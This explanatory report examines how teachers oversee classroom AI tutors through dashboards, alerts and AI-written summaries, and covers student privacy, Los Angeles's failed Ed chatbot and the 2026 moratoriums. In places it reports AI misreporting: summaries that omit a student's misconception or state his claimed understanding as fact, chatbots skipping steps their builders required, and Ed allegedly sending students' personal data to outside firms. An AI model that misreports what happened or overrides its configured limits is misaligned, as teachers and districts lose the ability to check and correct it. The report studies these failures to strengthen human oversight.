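Part of the benefit may have come from students knowing they were being watched. Even when the glasses showed only basic data, students were less likely to "game" the program, for example by clicking through hints to reach the answer. One teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* warned that parents might object to surveillance. The result also may not fully carry over to chatbots, because they have a weaker basis than a rule-based tutor for reporting that a student is stuck.

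### Teachers return to the same students

Live information can help only if it changes what teachers do. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, analysed a school year of data from 339 students in 14 American classes that used MATHia, another rule-based maths tutor. Its dashboard has a button that teachers can press after helping a student. Teachers pressed it in 364 of 9,565 sessions, each covering one student's work in one class period.

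Students who had never received recorded help got it in 2.6% of their sessions, compared with 6.8% for those who had. The link between past and current help weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for idleness and for differences between students and classes. Teachers responded to idleness at the time, and the odds of getting help were 2.7 times as high in sessions where a student was idle. But a student who was idle in one session was slightly less likely to get help in the next.

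This doesn't fit well with what teachers say they want. In separate interviews with nine maths teachers, Jin and colleagues heard a strong wish to spread attention fairly, and one teacher suggested that a student who had already been helped twice should get a one-to-one session later. But repeated help isn't necessarily unfair. Some students need more help or ask for it more often, and the data can't separate those reasons from habit.

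The benefit of a visit seems to be brief. Students who got help in a session tended to master slightly more new skills in that session, with a correlation of about 0.13. The next session showed no detectable gain in new skills and no clear drop in idleness. The visit may have helped with one problem, while the next session covered a different topic. Teachers also choose to visit struggling students, which makes their help look less effective than it is.

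The records are also incomplete. The researchers chose classes whose teachers used the button relatively often, yet only about 4% of sessions in those classes had recorded help. Short visits probably went unrecorded. Nobody noted what the teacher said, so giving the answer and asking a good question both count as help.

### An AI that joins the group

If a teacher can't reach every group, an AI could check in with some of them. Doherty, Perkoff and colleagues (2025) built the Jigsaw Interactive Agent (JIA) at the University of Colorado Boulder and describe it in *Piecing Together Teamwork*. In a jigsaw activity, each student becomes the expert on one part of a topic, here a type of electronic sensor, and the group then combines what its members know.

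JIA transcribes the group's talk and classifies every ten seconds of it as students working separately, sharing information, being stuck, or collaborating well enough to leave alone. A language model then drafts a message to suit the state, such as a question for a group that is stuck. In testing, the classifier was right 62% of the time, far better than a random guess among the four states, but acting on a new reading every ten seconds would still cause many needless interruptions. The designers therefore had JIA act on the most common state over the past minute.

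In the trial, an expert from the research team watched each group by video and could accept, edit, reject or ignore each of JIA's drafts before students saw it. On average, the expert accepted 6.3 drafts per session, edited one, rejected 5.5 and ignored 3.3 that were suitable but badly timed. Fewer than half of the drafts reached the students, whereas Eedi's tutors sent about three-quarters unchanged. Some of JIA's drafts referred to light sensors, which were not part of the activity. Deciding when to interrupt a group is probably also harder than replying to a student who has just written a message.

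The trial took place in a laboratory with 145 students aged 12 to 17, in 58 groups of two or three. Some groups had no agent, some had JIA with the expert checking its drafts, and some had an expert secretly writing all of JIA's messages. Automated analysis rated the talk as more respectful in the groups with the AI's drafts than in either of the others. Students reported significantly less social loafing, or leaving the work to others, only when the expert wrote the messages, although Doherty and colleagues credit the agent in their abstract. They suggest that an expert who saw a student slumped in a chair could type something at once, while the language model received only the group's speech.

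The designers left a person to judge whether each message was true, relevant and well timed, but that person was a researcher watching only one group. A class of 28 might form ten groups, which at the trial's rate would mean about 160 drafts to check in one activity. JIA is meant for moments when the teacher can't get to a group, so she can't check its messages then either.

### Missed alerts, false alarms and quiet students

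Suppose the equations teacher has a dashboard like ClassAid's and no assistants. While she spends three minutes helping one student, an alert appears for another who has received three solutions in a row. ClassAid keeps an alert on the screen until someone marks it as handled, so she will probably see it when she gets back. Until then, the AI may keep giving the student solutions. It would be safer for the software to switch that student to hints automatically and let the teacher reverse the change, because a missed alert would then inconvenience the student rather than set back their learning.

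False alarms can wear down a teacher's attention, as they do a safeguarding lead's. A student who already understands equations may finish in two minutes and look the same as one who copied, but lowering the limit to one minute would miss more copying. Opening the conversation doesn't always show which of these happened. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that instructors may find it hard to tell productive use from over-reliance even with the data in front of them.

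Students who never trigger an alert are the hardest to help, and ClassAid's rules can miss many of them. The agent alert works only in automatic mode, so a student whom the teacher has switched to technical help can collect solutions for the rest of the lesson without triggering it. The process alert depends on students clicking "dislike", which they did only 24 times in response to 1,107 messages. Each alert requires three dislikes, so there could have been at most eight. The outcome alert can't flag students who don't finish.

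A student who reads hints without understanding them, types a little now and then and never completes the task would therefore trigger no alert. If he stops altogether, the assistant offers him help after four minutes, but this triggers none of the teacher's three alerts either. In the trial, three staff could make up for this by opening nearly every conversation. One teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* hoped to use flags as her "go-to" instead of checking each student. A teacher who did that would have no reason to open this student's conversation.

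Jin and colleagues propose that dashboards also list the students a teacher has not visited recently, and suggest that teachers quickly check on every student at the start of a session. Neither measure depends on the software detecting a problem. The equations teacher could also open two conversations each lesson from students who had no alert. That would cover a class of 28 in about 14 lessons and show her how often a student was in trouble while the dashboard showed nothing.

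## Reading students' conversations afterwards: summaries, privacy and trust

Reviewing conversations after the lesson keeps no student waiting, but reading a whole class's chats can still take a teacher nearly an hour. Some platforms therefore give teachers an AI-written summary of each conversation. This saves most of that time, but teachers then depend on one AI to learn what another did. Summaries also raise the question of whether teachers should be able to read the transcripts at all.

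### Logs, summaries and common questions in Colleague AI

Colleague AI, whose classroom chatbot Washington teachers configured with their own prompts, lets teachers open the full log of any conversation. A Conversation Summary briefly describes one student's exchange. Student Growth Insights shows the most common questions, recurring themes and signs of student engagement across many conversations, for the whole class or for one student.

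*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seven-week pilot in spring 2025 with 21 secondary teachers and more than 600 students. Teachers rated over 140 conversation summaries on five qualities, answering yes (no changes needed), partially (minor issues) or no (several problems) for each.

| Quality | Summaries rated "yes" |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 90% |
| Accuracy, relevance, completeness, usefulness | About two-thirds on each |
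| All five | Half |

Only four summaries got a "no" on more than one quality, so bad ones were rare. But teachers rated the summaries higher for clarity than for accuracy, and clarity is the only quality a teacher can judge without knowing what the student wrote. About a third had at least a minor accuracy problem, which would be nine summaries in a class of 28. The true figure could be higher, because Liu and colleagues don't say how closely teachers compared each summary with its conversation, and a teacher who only skimmed the conversation could easily miss an omission.

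The software had trouble with very short messages and with students who were frustrated with the chatbot. It also misjudged some curious students who spent their conversations testing what the chatbot could do. It tended to report that they were less engaged and needed academic support. Their teachers recognised the mistake because they knew the students. A substitute, or a teacher in the first week of term, might have put them in a remedial group.

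Teachers found the lists of common questions most valuable, and used them to decide what to reteach, which examples to add and which skills to practise. Errors should affect these lists less than individual summaries, because misreading one conversation out of 28 will rarely change the most common question. But the ratings don't confirm this. Teachers judged 53% of the class reports completely accurate, compared with 66% of the individual ones, though they rated only 15 class reports.

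The findings have several limits. The teachers were volunteers from one region, not all of them completed the surveys, and the researchers did not observe lessons. Four of the nine authors worked for Colleague AI. The teachers had only about a week set aside for the insights, near the end of the project, and nobody measured whether the reteaching helped.

It is also unclear how often teachers review conversations when no researcher asks them to. Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, followed 2,891 teachers who used the platform in 12 Washington districts in autumn 2025. Lesson planning made up 60% to 99% of use in every district, so students' conversations were at most a modest part of teachers' use.

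### A dashboard that hides the transcript

Teachers using Colleague AI can read students' full conversations but will usually read a summary. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* describes MRDash, a Japanese prototype for university courses that shows instructors a summary and hides the transcript.

The researchers began by discussing the idea with four instructors and two students, and identified three problems. The first is surveillance, because students who feel watched may stop asking candid questions. The second is workload, since nobody can read every chat. The third is knowing when to act.

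In MRDash, one AI tutors the student, and a filter removes sensitive information before the system stores the conversation. When the session ends, a second AI sorts the student's messages into types and groups these under planning (understanding the task and choosing an approach), monitoring (checking progress and fixing errors) and optimisation (improving a solution). If a student pastes in eight error messages and never asks about the task itself, the AI would group almost all of their messages under monitoring.

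The AI uses this mix and the conversation to write a short account of what the student wanted, where she had difficulty and how the session went. It also flags possible risks, such as the student asking directly for answers, not checking them or repeating a misconception, and adds a brief note to guide the instructor's follow-up. The instructor sees all this under the student's name.

Six instructors and eight students tried the prototype in a workshop. The prototype contained 230 real sessions from 22 students in an introductory programming course, with the students' names replaced. On a five-point scale, the instructors gave it an average of 4.67 for saving time, 4.50 for usefulness and 4.17 for privacy.

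All six also agreed that the summaries were trustworthy. But they had no transcripts to check them against, so they could judge only by appearance, which is a poor basis for calibrated trust. One instructor pointed out this problem and asked for an option to inspect the details for students at risk. Another suggested letting students choose how much to show. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet validated the risk signals or studied whether students ask fewer questions when an instructor receives summaries.

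The students were mostly comfortable with the summaries and willing to share which concepts they found difficult. Individual students objected to sharing the conversation itself, how many questions they had asked, or their immature ideas and wrong hypotheses. One warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set students against teachers. By these standards, MRDash still reveals a lot, even though instructors can't read the students' words. It displays the number of messages in each session and can flag repeated misconceptions and copying, so instructors receive some of the conclusions that students least wanted them to draw.

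ITAS, an AI tutor for a quantum computing course at Old Dominion University in Virginia, restricts access further. The instructor can ask a second AI about patterns in the class but never sees an individual student's conversation (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026, *From Prototype to Classroom*). In one case, this AI reported that students were leaving a lecture video after about 42 minutes, shortly before material that none of the exercises covered. The instructor then added exercises on that material.

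The AI also detected that one student had watched a lot of video without writing any code or asking a question, but it did not name the student. The instructor therefore knew that someone probably needed help, but not who. The pilot had only five students, so anonymity was weak and the instructor might have guessed. Even in this system, the most private of these, the developers had to read the logged conversations themselves to look for the tutor's mistakes and find out whether it worked.

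| | Full transcripts | Reports on individual students | Class patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MRDash | Hidden | Yes, with risk signals | Yes |
| ITAS | No | No | Yes |

### When one AI summarises another

Suppose a student asks a tutor for help with 3x + 6 = 15. With a hint, he subtracts 6 and gets 3x = 9. He then writes that x is 6, because 9 − 3 = 6. He has read 3x as 3 + x. The tutor asks him what 3x means, he types "idk", and the tutor tells him to divide by 3, which gives x = 3. He writes "oh ok i get it now" and the tutor congratulates him. That evening, his teacher reads this summary:

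> The student worked on a two-step equation. He was unsure how to deal with the 6 but managed it with a hint. By the end, he understood how to find x.

Most of the summary is true, but it omits what his teacher most needed to know: his misconception and the fact that the tutor gave him the last step. It also reports his claim to understand as a fact. Because she sees only the summary, she gives him harder equations instead of spending two minutes with him on what 3x means, as she would have done with the transcript.

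Both kinds of error are common. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked AI-written summaries of 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. About 30% of the summaries left out at least one whole message, usually from the middle of the conversation, where the student in the earlier example revealed his misconception. About 21% presented a speaker's claim as fact. By a strict definition, 70% had at least one error that changed, reordered or added to what the speakers said.

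These figures probably overstate the problem for schools. A summary is supposed to leave things out, the conversations were not tutoring sessions, and the summaries came from Llama 3.3, now an old model. But even a much better model has to predict which details matter to a particular teacher.

Teachers may also trust summaries more than they should. In *LearnLens* (2025), a study of another classroom dashboard, teachers trusted the AI's summaries of students' answers even after researchers reminded them that language models can produce unsupported information. One teacher explained that the summaries came from the data. The teachers were sceptical only when the AI went beyond the data, for example by suggesting changes to a lesson plan, but a summary can also misreport the data it comes from. Teachers who tried a reading dashboard in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025) were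 warier, and worried about AI-generated insights that they couldn't verify against the raw data.

The simplest safeguard is a spot check. The teacher could pick five of the 28 conversations at random and compare each transcript with its summary, which would take about ten minutes. If seven of the summaries omitted something important, she would have a 79% chance of picking at least one of them. If only this student's summary did, her chance of picking it would be 18%. Spot checks can therefore show her how far to trust the summaries in general, but she can't rely on them to catch a single bad one. She should choose at random because his summary looks fine, so she would have no other reason to open his transcript.

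It would also help if each statement in the summary linked to the messages behind it. Clicking on "understood" would take the teacher to "oh ok i get it now", with the tutor's solution just above, and she would see at once that the student had not worked it out himself. But links would only help her check what is in the summary. If it had mentioned only that he practised two-step equations, she would have had no reason to click and might never have found the misconception.

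Ramnath and colleagues tested whether language models could find the errors in their summaries. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5 scored 83% at detecting missing messages but only 55% at detecting changes of meaning. A second AI model might therefore catch more of the omissions, while teachers could use the links to check for changes of meaning. Ordinary software could report some facts by searching the log, such as that the tutor wrote "x = 3" before the student did.

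### Where teachers and students disagree

Who should read a summary is a separate question from how accurate it is. To compare students' and teachers' views, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, separately interviewed 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany about eight illustrated stories of AI in a classroom. The stories covered four kinds of decision: what to study, when to get help, whom to work with and who sees the data. Each kind had two stories, one in which students had control and one in which the AI did, and every story had both a happy and an unhappy ending. Designers call this method speed dating because people react quickly to many possible futures, including systems they have never used.

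The researchers sorted the answers into 438 narrow themes, then matched each student theme with a teacher theme on the same topic where they could, producing 55 pairs. This method reveals disagreements that a broad comparison would obscure, but it excludes student themes with no teacher counterpart, so it may miss some concerns that only students had.

| Topic | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
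| The AI's judgement | It makes mistakes and can't see friendships or moods | Agreed, and wanted to be able to overrule it |
| Choosing their own tasks | Wanted some choice, but expected some classmates to pick easy work | Agreed, and saw a need to guide them |
| Whom students trust | Their teachers more than the AI | Many feared that students would trust the AI more |
| Monitoring | Adds to the pressure they already feel at school | Shared the worry, but thought a good relationship could ease it |
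| Sharing data | Willing to share with their own teacher, but wanted control over who else sees it | Wanted data on everyone, and were reluctant to let students decide |

The disagreement about trust is the most surprising, and it could do harm. Nagashima and colleagues point out that a teacher who wrongly believes students prefer the AI's judgement may offer less of the help they want from her.

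One teacher expected low-performing students to be the first to refuse to share their data, which would leave the teacher with information mainly about the students who needed the least help. This is a strong argument against letting students opt out completely. Another teacher suggested that a student might feel less pressure if he didn't know the software was notifying the teacher. Hiding the notifications is much harder to defend, because the student would probably trust both the teacher and the software less once he found out.

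The study helps identify what to ask about, but it does not show how common each view is. The sample was small, and the students and teachers did not know one another. They were reacting to imagined situations that featured adaptive tutoring software, not chatbots.

A larger survey suggests that students care about the kind of data as well as who sees it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary students in China what data they would accept an AI maths tutor using. About three-quarters accepted the use of their problem-solving steps (74.5%) or their frequent types of mistake (73.0%). Fewer accepted the use of data on how long they had been stuck (55.2%) or whether they were paying attention (34.8%). The question was about the AI's use of the data, not a teacher's. Students may be less relaxed about their mistakes when a teacher will read about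 them, like the student who wanted to keep wrong hypotheses private.

### Students who want their teacher to read

Students have asked for more of the teacher's attention in grading. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on another part of the Colleague AI pilot, in which 19 teachers collected 936 pieces of student work and the AI graded most of them. Teachers often liked the written comments but distrusted the scores. One teacher had set an assessment worth 10 points, but the AI marked some students out of 20.

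Students questioned the results too. An English teacher's students were confused by positive comments next to low scores, and asked the teacher to confirm that the grades were accurate. When a science teacher asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, although they liked the idea of using the AI to check work before handing it in. The students wanted to know that a person had read their work, not simply to get better feedback, since the teacher thought the AI's feedback was already better than the teacher's own.

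This is thin evidence about students, because the researchers relied on teachers' reports and did not speak to the students themselves. But it raises the question of what a teacher needs to do before vouching for AI feedback. One English teacher pasted the AI's comments into a chatbot and asked it for a paragraph "in teacher voice". That is harmless if the teacher has read the student's work, but otherwise it falsely suggests to the student that someone has read it.

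Students want teachers to read their essays but not their chats, seemingly because they want their writing to be read only by whoever they had in mind when they wrote it. They write essays for the teacher, but they may ask an AI tutor questions they were too embarrassed to ask the teacher.

### What each side needs in order to trust the system

If that is right, students need to know before they type who can read the conversation and what may follow from it. A useful notice would explain that the teacher sees a summary, that parents and classmates see nothing, and that practice conversations don't count towards grades; "teachers may monitor use" is too vague. Students should also be able to see and correct their own summaries. For example, the student with the equation might admit that he hadn't really understood. Seeing the summaries could also help students learn, since several at the MRDash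 workshop thought the summaries would show them gaps they had missed.

A teacher needs some information about every student, especially those who would opt out. She also needs to be able to check the evidence for a summary before she acts on it, and to overrule conclusions that don't fit what she knows about the student. These needs are mostly compatible with the students' needs, except over opting out. A reasonable compromise is for every student to share which topics they worked on and where they had difficulty, and to have more control over whether the rest is shared.

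Trust in teacher oversight depends partly on students' relationships with their teachers, which software can't supply. In the German study, one student didn't communicate much with a teacher because they disliked that teacher, and a teacher with 28 years' experience thought that students' fear of monitoring depended on how much they trusted the teacher. Whether students see the same dashboard as support or surveillance could therefore vary from one classroom to the next.

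### How much should the teacher be able to read?

The best arguments for full access to transcripts are safety and accountability. A student might mention trouble at home in words that no safeguarding alert picks up, and a summary of a lesson on equations might leave the remark out. A teacher who knows him and who read the transcript could recognise what the remark means. If a parent complains that the AI tutor humiliated a child or taught her something false, only the transcript can show what the tutor said.

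Safety is a weaker reason to give teachers full access to transcripts than it seems. Reading the transcripts from one lesson takes nearly an hour, so a teacher will leave most of them unopened, and a school needs safeguarding alerts whatever its policy on access. Full access matters most when someone has a reason to look and needs the student's exact words. Accountability is a stronger reason for full access, because nobody can properly check an AI tutor through summaries that may share its faults.

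Restricting teachers' access to conversations may protect students' candour as well as their privacy. Some computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* found an AI tutor less judgemental and easier to approach than a person, an advantage that could disappear if the teacher reads everything. However, a language teacher in the Colleague AI pilot reported that multilingual students who had been reluctant to speak in class gained confidence by practising with the AI, then joined in more. The teacher could open every log on that platform, so students don't always hold back when teachers have access.

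Students are plausibly less candid when a teacher can read their conversations, but none of these studies compared what students write with and without a teacher able to read it, so the size of the effect is unknown. A school system could measure it by randomly choosing some classes to have private conversations for a term, with safeguarding alerts still in place, and comparing how many questions students ask and how basic those questions are.

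The right balance also depends on age. Restricted access is a reasonable default for the adults who used MRDash and ITAS. But a school has a duty of care towards a twelve-year-old, so it would be hard to justify a system that never let any staff read her conversations.

For most schools, the best arrangement is probably for teachers to see summaries by default and open a transcript when they have a reason, such as an alert, a complaint or a summary that doesn't fit the student they know. The system would record who opened the transcript and why, and the student could see that record unless this might put a child at risk. To check the tutor and the summaries, a colleague who doesn't teach the class could read a random sample with the names removed. The class teacher could also do this, but might recognise students from their writing.

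A teacher who can't browse conversations freely will occasionally miss a remark that she would have understood and the software did not. The conversations would also not be fully private, since MRDash and ITAS both store them even though instructors can't read them. Before students start typing, a school should tell them that the system keeps what they write and explain in which circumstances an adult will read it.

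## Los Angeles: a district chatbot that failed, and a moratorium

To tell students truthfully where their conversations go, a school must know what its supplier does with them. In 2024, an engineer who had worked on the Los Angeles school district's new chatbot alleged that it handled students' personal information in ways that would have broken the supplier's contract. By the time the allegation became public, the supplier had furloughed most of its staff and the district had switched the chatbot off.

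### What Ed was for

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, launched a chatbot named Ed, with the face of a smiling sun, in March 2024. AllHere, a Boston startup that had set out to reduce absenteeism, built it under a contract worth up to about $6 million over five years. Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, recall that superintendent Alberto Carvalho promoted it as a "personal assistant" for students and families that would answer questions about grades and upcoming tests in several languages and help improve attendance and academic results.

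To answer a parent who asks "what grade does my child have in math?", Ed needed the child's record, which a maths tutor can do without. According to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*, Ed relied on large amounts of student data, including academic performance and special education accommodations.

Within months, AllHere had furloughed most of its employees, its founder had left, and the district had taken Ed offline before many people had used it. The company filed for bankruptcy late that summer. Blume (2026), in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*, reports that the district estimated its cost so far at about $3 million.

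### Allegations and findings

Investigators have since looked into the founder, the data and the superintendent. None of these inquiries appears to have produced a verdict or a published finding.

| Subject | Allegation | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Joanna Smith-Griffin, AllHere's founder | She defrauded investors of nearly $10 million | Prosecutors charged her in November 2024; she appeared to be negotiating a plea in early 2026 |
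| AllHere's handling of student data | Ed exposed personal information unnecessarily | The district's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024 |
| Alberto Carvalho, superintendent | Authorities have not disclosed one | The FBI searched his home and office in February 2026; he resigned in June, denies wrongdoing and faced no charges at that time |

The founder is charged with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The charges concern what she told investors about the company's finances, so a conviction would not show whether Ed gave good answers or kept data safe.

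The charges still matter to schools buying software. The Miami Herald's *Why a consultant with Carvalho ties got her Broward home raided* reports the apparent plea talks and describes an indictment that accuses her of inflating AllHere's revenue, cash flow and customer base. If that is true, investors with their own money at stake missed it, and a school district could easily have missed it too. Districts should check a supplier's accounts and call the customers it claims to have, but they should also plan for the supplier to fail.

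The data allegations come from Chris Whiteley, a senior director of software engineering whom AllHere laid off in April 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he told The 74, an education news site, that Ed shared prompts containing students' personal information with outside companies that didn't need it, and that overseas servers processed seven of every eight requests. He also said he had warned district officials and nobody replied. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that the district's inspector general did later interview him.

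### Checking AllHere's human in the loop

AllHere described its oversight in *Integrating “Humans in the Loop” for Effective AI*, an article published soon after the launch. The company said trained, background-checked staff worked around the clock to supervise conversations, handle those that were too subtle for the chatbot, and use its mistakes to improve it.

In an invented example in the article, a user asks about the symptoms of COVID-19, and the chatbot replies that it is a type of flu caused by the influenza virus. A moderator notices, joins the conversation with a correct answer and flags the exchange so that colleagues can find the cause of the error.

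Strictly speaking, this moderator is on the loop rather than in it, because the user has already read the false answer. The example also depends on somebody reading the conversation. A chatbot often won't flag its own mistakes, so the moderator would have to follow ordinary conversations as well as the ones the software escalates. If 1% of the district's roughly 378,000 students each got ten messages from Ed one evening, reading them all at ten seconds a message would take 105 hours, or 26 people working for four hours without a break. To tell that Ed had given a parent the wrong maths grade, a moderator would also have to open the child's record, which would create another privacy risk.

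AllHere may have had enough moderators, or may have read only a sample. The article doesn't give their number, the share of conversations they read or how quickly they stepped in, so a district would have had to ask for evidence:

| What AllHere described | What a district could ask to see |
|---|---|
| People supervise conversations | Logs of which conversations a person opened, when, and what they changed |
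| Trained, background-checked staff work around the clock | A named reviewer for every shift, proof of the checks, and replies to test messages sent at 3 a.m. |
| Staff correct errors and fix the cause | A dated list of errors, and permission to put the same questions to the chatbot again |

A district has to write these rights into the contract, because a supplier has little reason to share its logs after the sale. The district should also ask who pays the reviewers. AllHere's moderators were its own staff, so human oversight depended on the company's finances, just as the software did. Nobody seems to have established whether anyone was still moderating Ed in its last weeks.

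### What only an institution can check

When a student asked Ed a question, AllHere's software added other text before sending it to a language model. Whiteley alleged that this text included personal information even when it was irrelevant, according to Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*. If a student asked whether there was school on Friday and the software added a note about the student's disability, a teacher reading the conversation would see a harmless question and a correct answer. Only someone who could inspect the outgoing prompt would know about the note.

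With that access, an engineer from the district could easily test the allegation by asking Ed twenty simple questions from a dummy account, then reading what left the system and where it went. The district's public defence was weaker than such a test. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) quotes a statement in which the district said that it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance and that the contract obliged AllHere to comply too. That clause gives the district grounds to complain about a breach, but someone still has to discover it.

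Contract clauses protect the district even less when the supplier is failing. That July, according to LAist, the district said its rules would still stop AllHere from storing student data abroad without permission, whatever happened to the company. But a company in liquidation may have nobody left to delete the files and no money to pay damages. It would be safer for the district to keep the records on its own systems and give the supplier access that the district can withdraw at once. The contract could also require an independent check that the supplier has deleted any copies, and the district needs another way for families to look up grades as soon as the chatbot goes offline.

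The district did use its power to switch Ed off, but Education Week (2024) reported that the upheaval at AllHere appeared to have prompted the decision, so the shutdown was more a response to losing the supplier than an act of oversight. Experts told the publication that the district had not tightly defined the problem Ed was meant to solve, had chosen an inexperienced company and had set too ambitious a timetable. Peetz Stephens and colleagues report that Natalie Milman of George Washington University recommends testing a tool with a small group and then taking public comment. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, which would have forced the district to do much of this.

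Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin adds that several people should vet a supplier. This is especially important when the head of the organisation is the product's chief promoter. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, found a calendar invitation for a January 2023 meeting between top district leaders, AllHere's chief executive and a consultant close to Carvalho. A meeting before a contract is a good reason to have someone outside the superintendent's office judge the bids, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

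No classroom teacher could have done any of this alone. The teachers' union called for an investigation and insisted that future AI tools be subject to collective bargaining. That would give teachers as a group some influence over what the district buys, but they would still need someone else to read the logs.

### Two moratoriums

On 2 September 2026, district officials told a school board committee that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. New York City, the largest US school district, announced its own restrictions the same day.

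| | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Students | All, about 378,000 | Preschool to 8th grade (age 13 or 14), nearly 600,000 |
| What is off limits | Generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets | Software that uses student-facing generative AI; companion chatbots in every grade |
| High schools | Same as other grades | Five pilots for at most 50,000 students, and career courses |
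| Staff | May use AI | May use it for planning, but not for grading or decisions about students |
| Official reasons | The board's limits on screen time; a review of teaching uses and safeguards | Young children need human teaching; the city wants a year to study the effects |

Both policies cover the 2026–27 school year. New York also exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, and lets those students and English learners keep other tools they need.

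Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. A quiet reversal would be harder now because parents and teachers in both cities have organised in favour of restrictions.

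New York's March draft left most of these decisions to individual teachers by putting almost all student use in a "yellow light" category. After an intense backlash, the chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the final policy gives the decision to the central office. Teachers lose some freedom, but they no longer have to make decisions that few of them could make properly, since the yellow-light category didn't help them find out where a company sends its data.

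The central office can't yet fully vet AI tools either. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, its approval process covers data privacy and security, while checks for algorithmic bias and effective teaching are still to come. For now, approval means only that a tool handles data acceptably. In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the New York City Mayor's Office promises a broader review that includes evidence of instructional impact.

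Senior administrators in Los Angeles imposed the moratorium on their own authority, reasoning that it followed the spirit of the board's vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of it during the meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). One member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the policy but was uncomfortable that the board hadn't authorised it. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reports. Having officials decide instead of teachers makes someone accountable only if it is clear who made the decision, and here even the elected board did not know.

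### Teachers in New York's pilots

The pilots require a trained educator to directly supervise all use, and each school can enter at most five classes. Students may use Edia, a maths coach, for 20 minutes a week in class but not for homework. England's tutoring programme has nearly the opposite emphasis, since the permanent secretary described the tools as homework support.

Such short sessions make oversight more realistic. At one message a minute per student, a class of 28 would still produce about an hour and a half of reading, but a teacher might manage to read three randomly chosen conversations in ten minutes. Another pilot uses Playlab, where chatbots built by earlier users often skipped steps those users had required, so teachers in that pilot would have good reason to check the conversations.

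The city is still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan, and campaigners have criticised the lack of metrics. It reviews schools' applications one by one, so the results will be hard to interpret, because schools keen enough to apply may differ from the rest. If more classes apply than the cap allows, choosing among them by lottery would cost almost nothing and give the city a fair comparison. The coalition advising the city is due to report in April 2027.

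### Enforcement, home use and lost practice

Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, thinks that switching off generative AI for entire schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). His reasons are that graphics programs, translation tools and even predictive text may now contain it, and that Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with that summary, but they can hardly avoid reading it.

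Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to give up for this reason. She is right, at least about chatbots, because a filter can block a known chatbot much more easily than one feature inside a slide program. Lee himself expects that districts mainly mean to turn off chatbots and tools that do students' work. The policies will miss some AI tools but still stop most AI tutoring on school devices.

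In *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (2026), education commentator David Ross points out that students can still open ChatGPT at home on their own devices and accounts. Los Angeles has no policy yet on such devices, and can track what students do on them only while they are logged into a district account. The moratorium therefore removes only the conversations that a teacher might have seen. This would be a strong objection if the moratorium pushed students towards unsupervised chatbots, but many already used them, and nobody has yet measured whether they now use them more.

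Ross also argues that schools have to teach students when to use AI and which thinking to do themselves. New York gives every high school student two 45-minute lessons on AI, which is enough to explain the risks but leaves little time to practise. Younger students lose all supervised practice. They probably lose little in mathematics or reading over a single year, judging by the weak results of the guarded maths chatbot in Turkey and the AI reading tutor.

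Some teachers want the policy to be stricter. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that it should restrict high school students more, because teenagers are especially vulnerable to relying on chatbots for emotional support. The city already prohibits companion chatbots in every grade, but a teenager in distress can type the same message to a maths-coaching chatbot. In a pilot class, an adult is at least nearby, but may not be looking at that student's screen.
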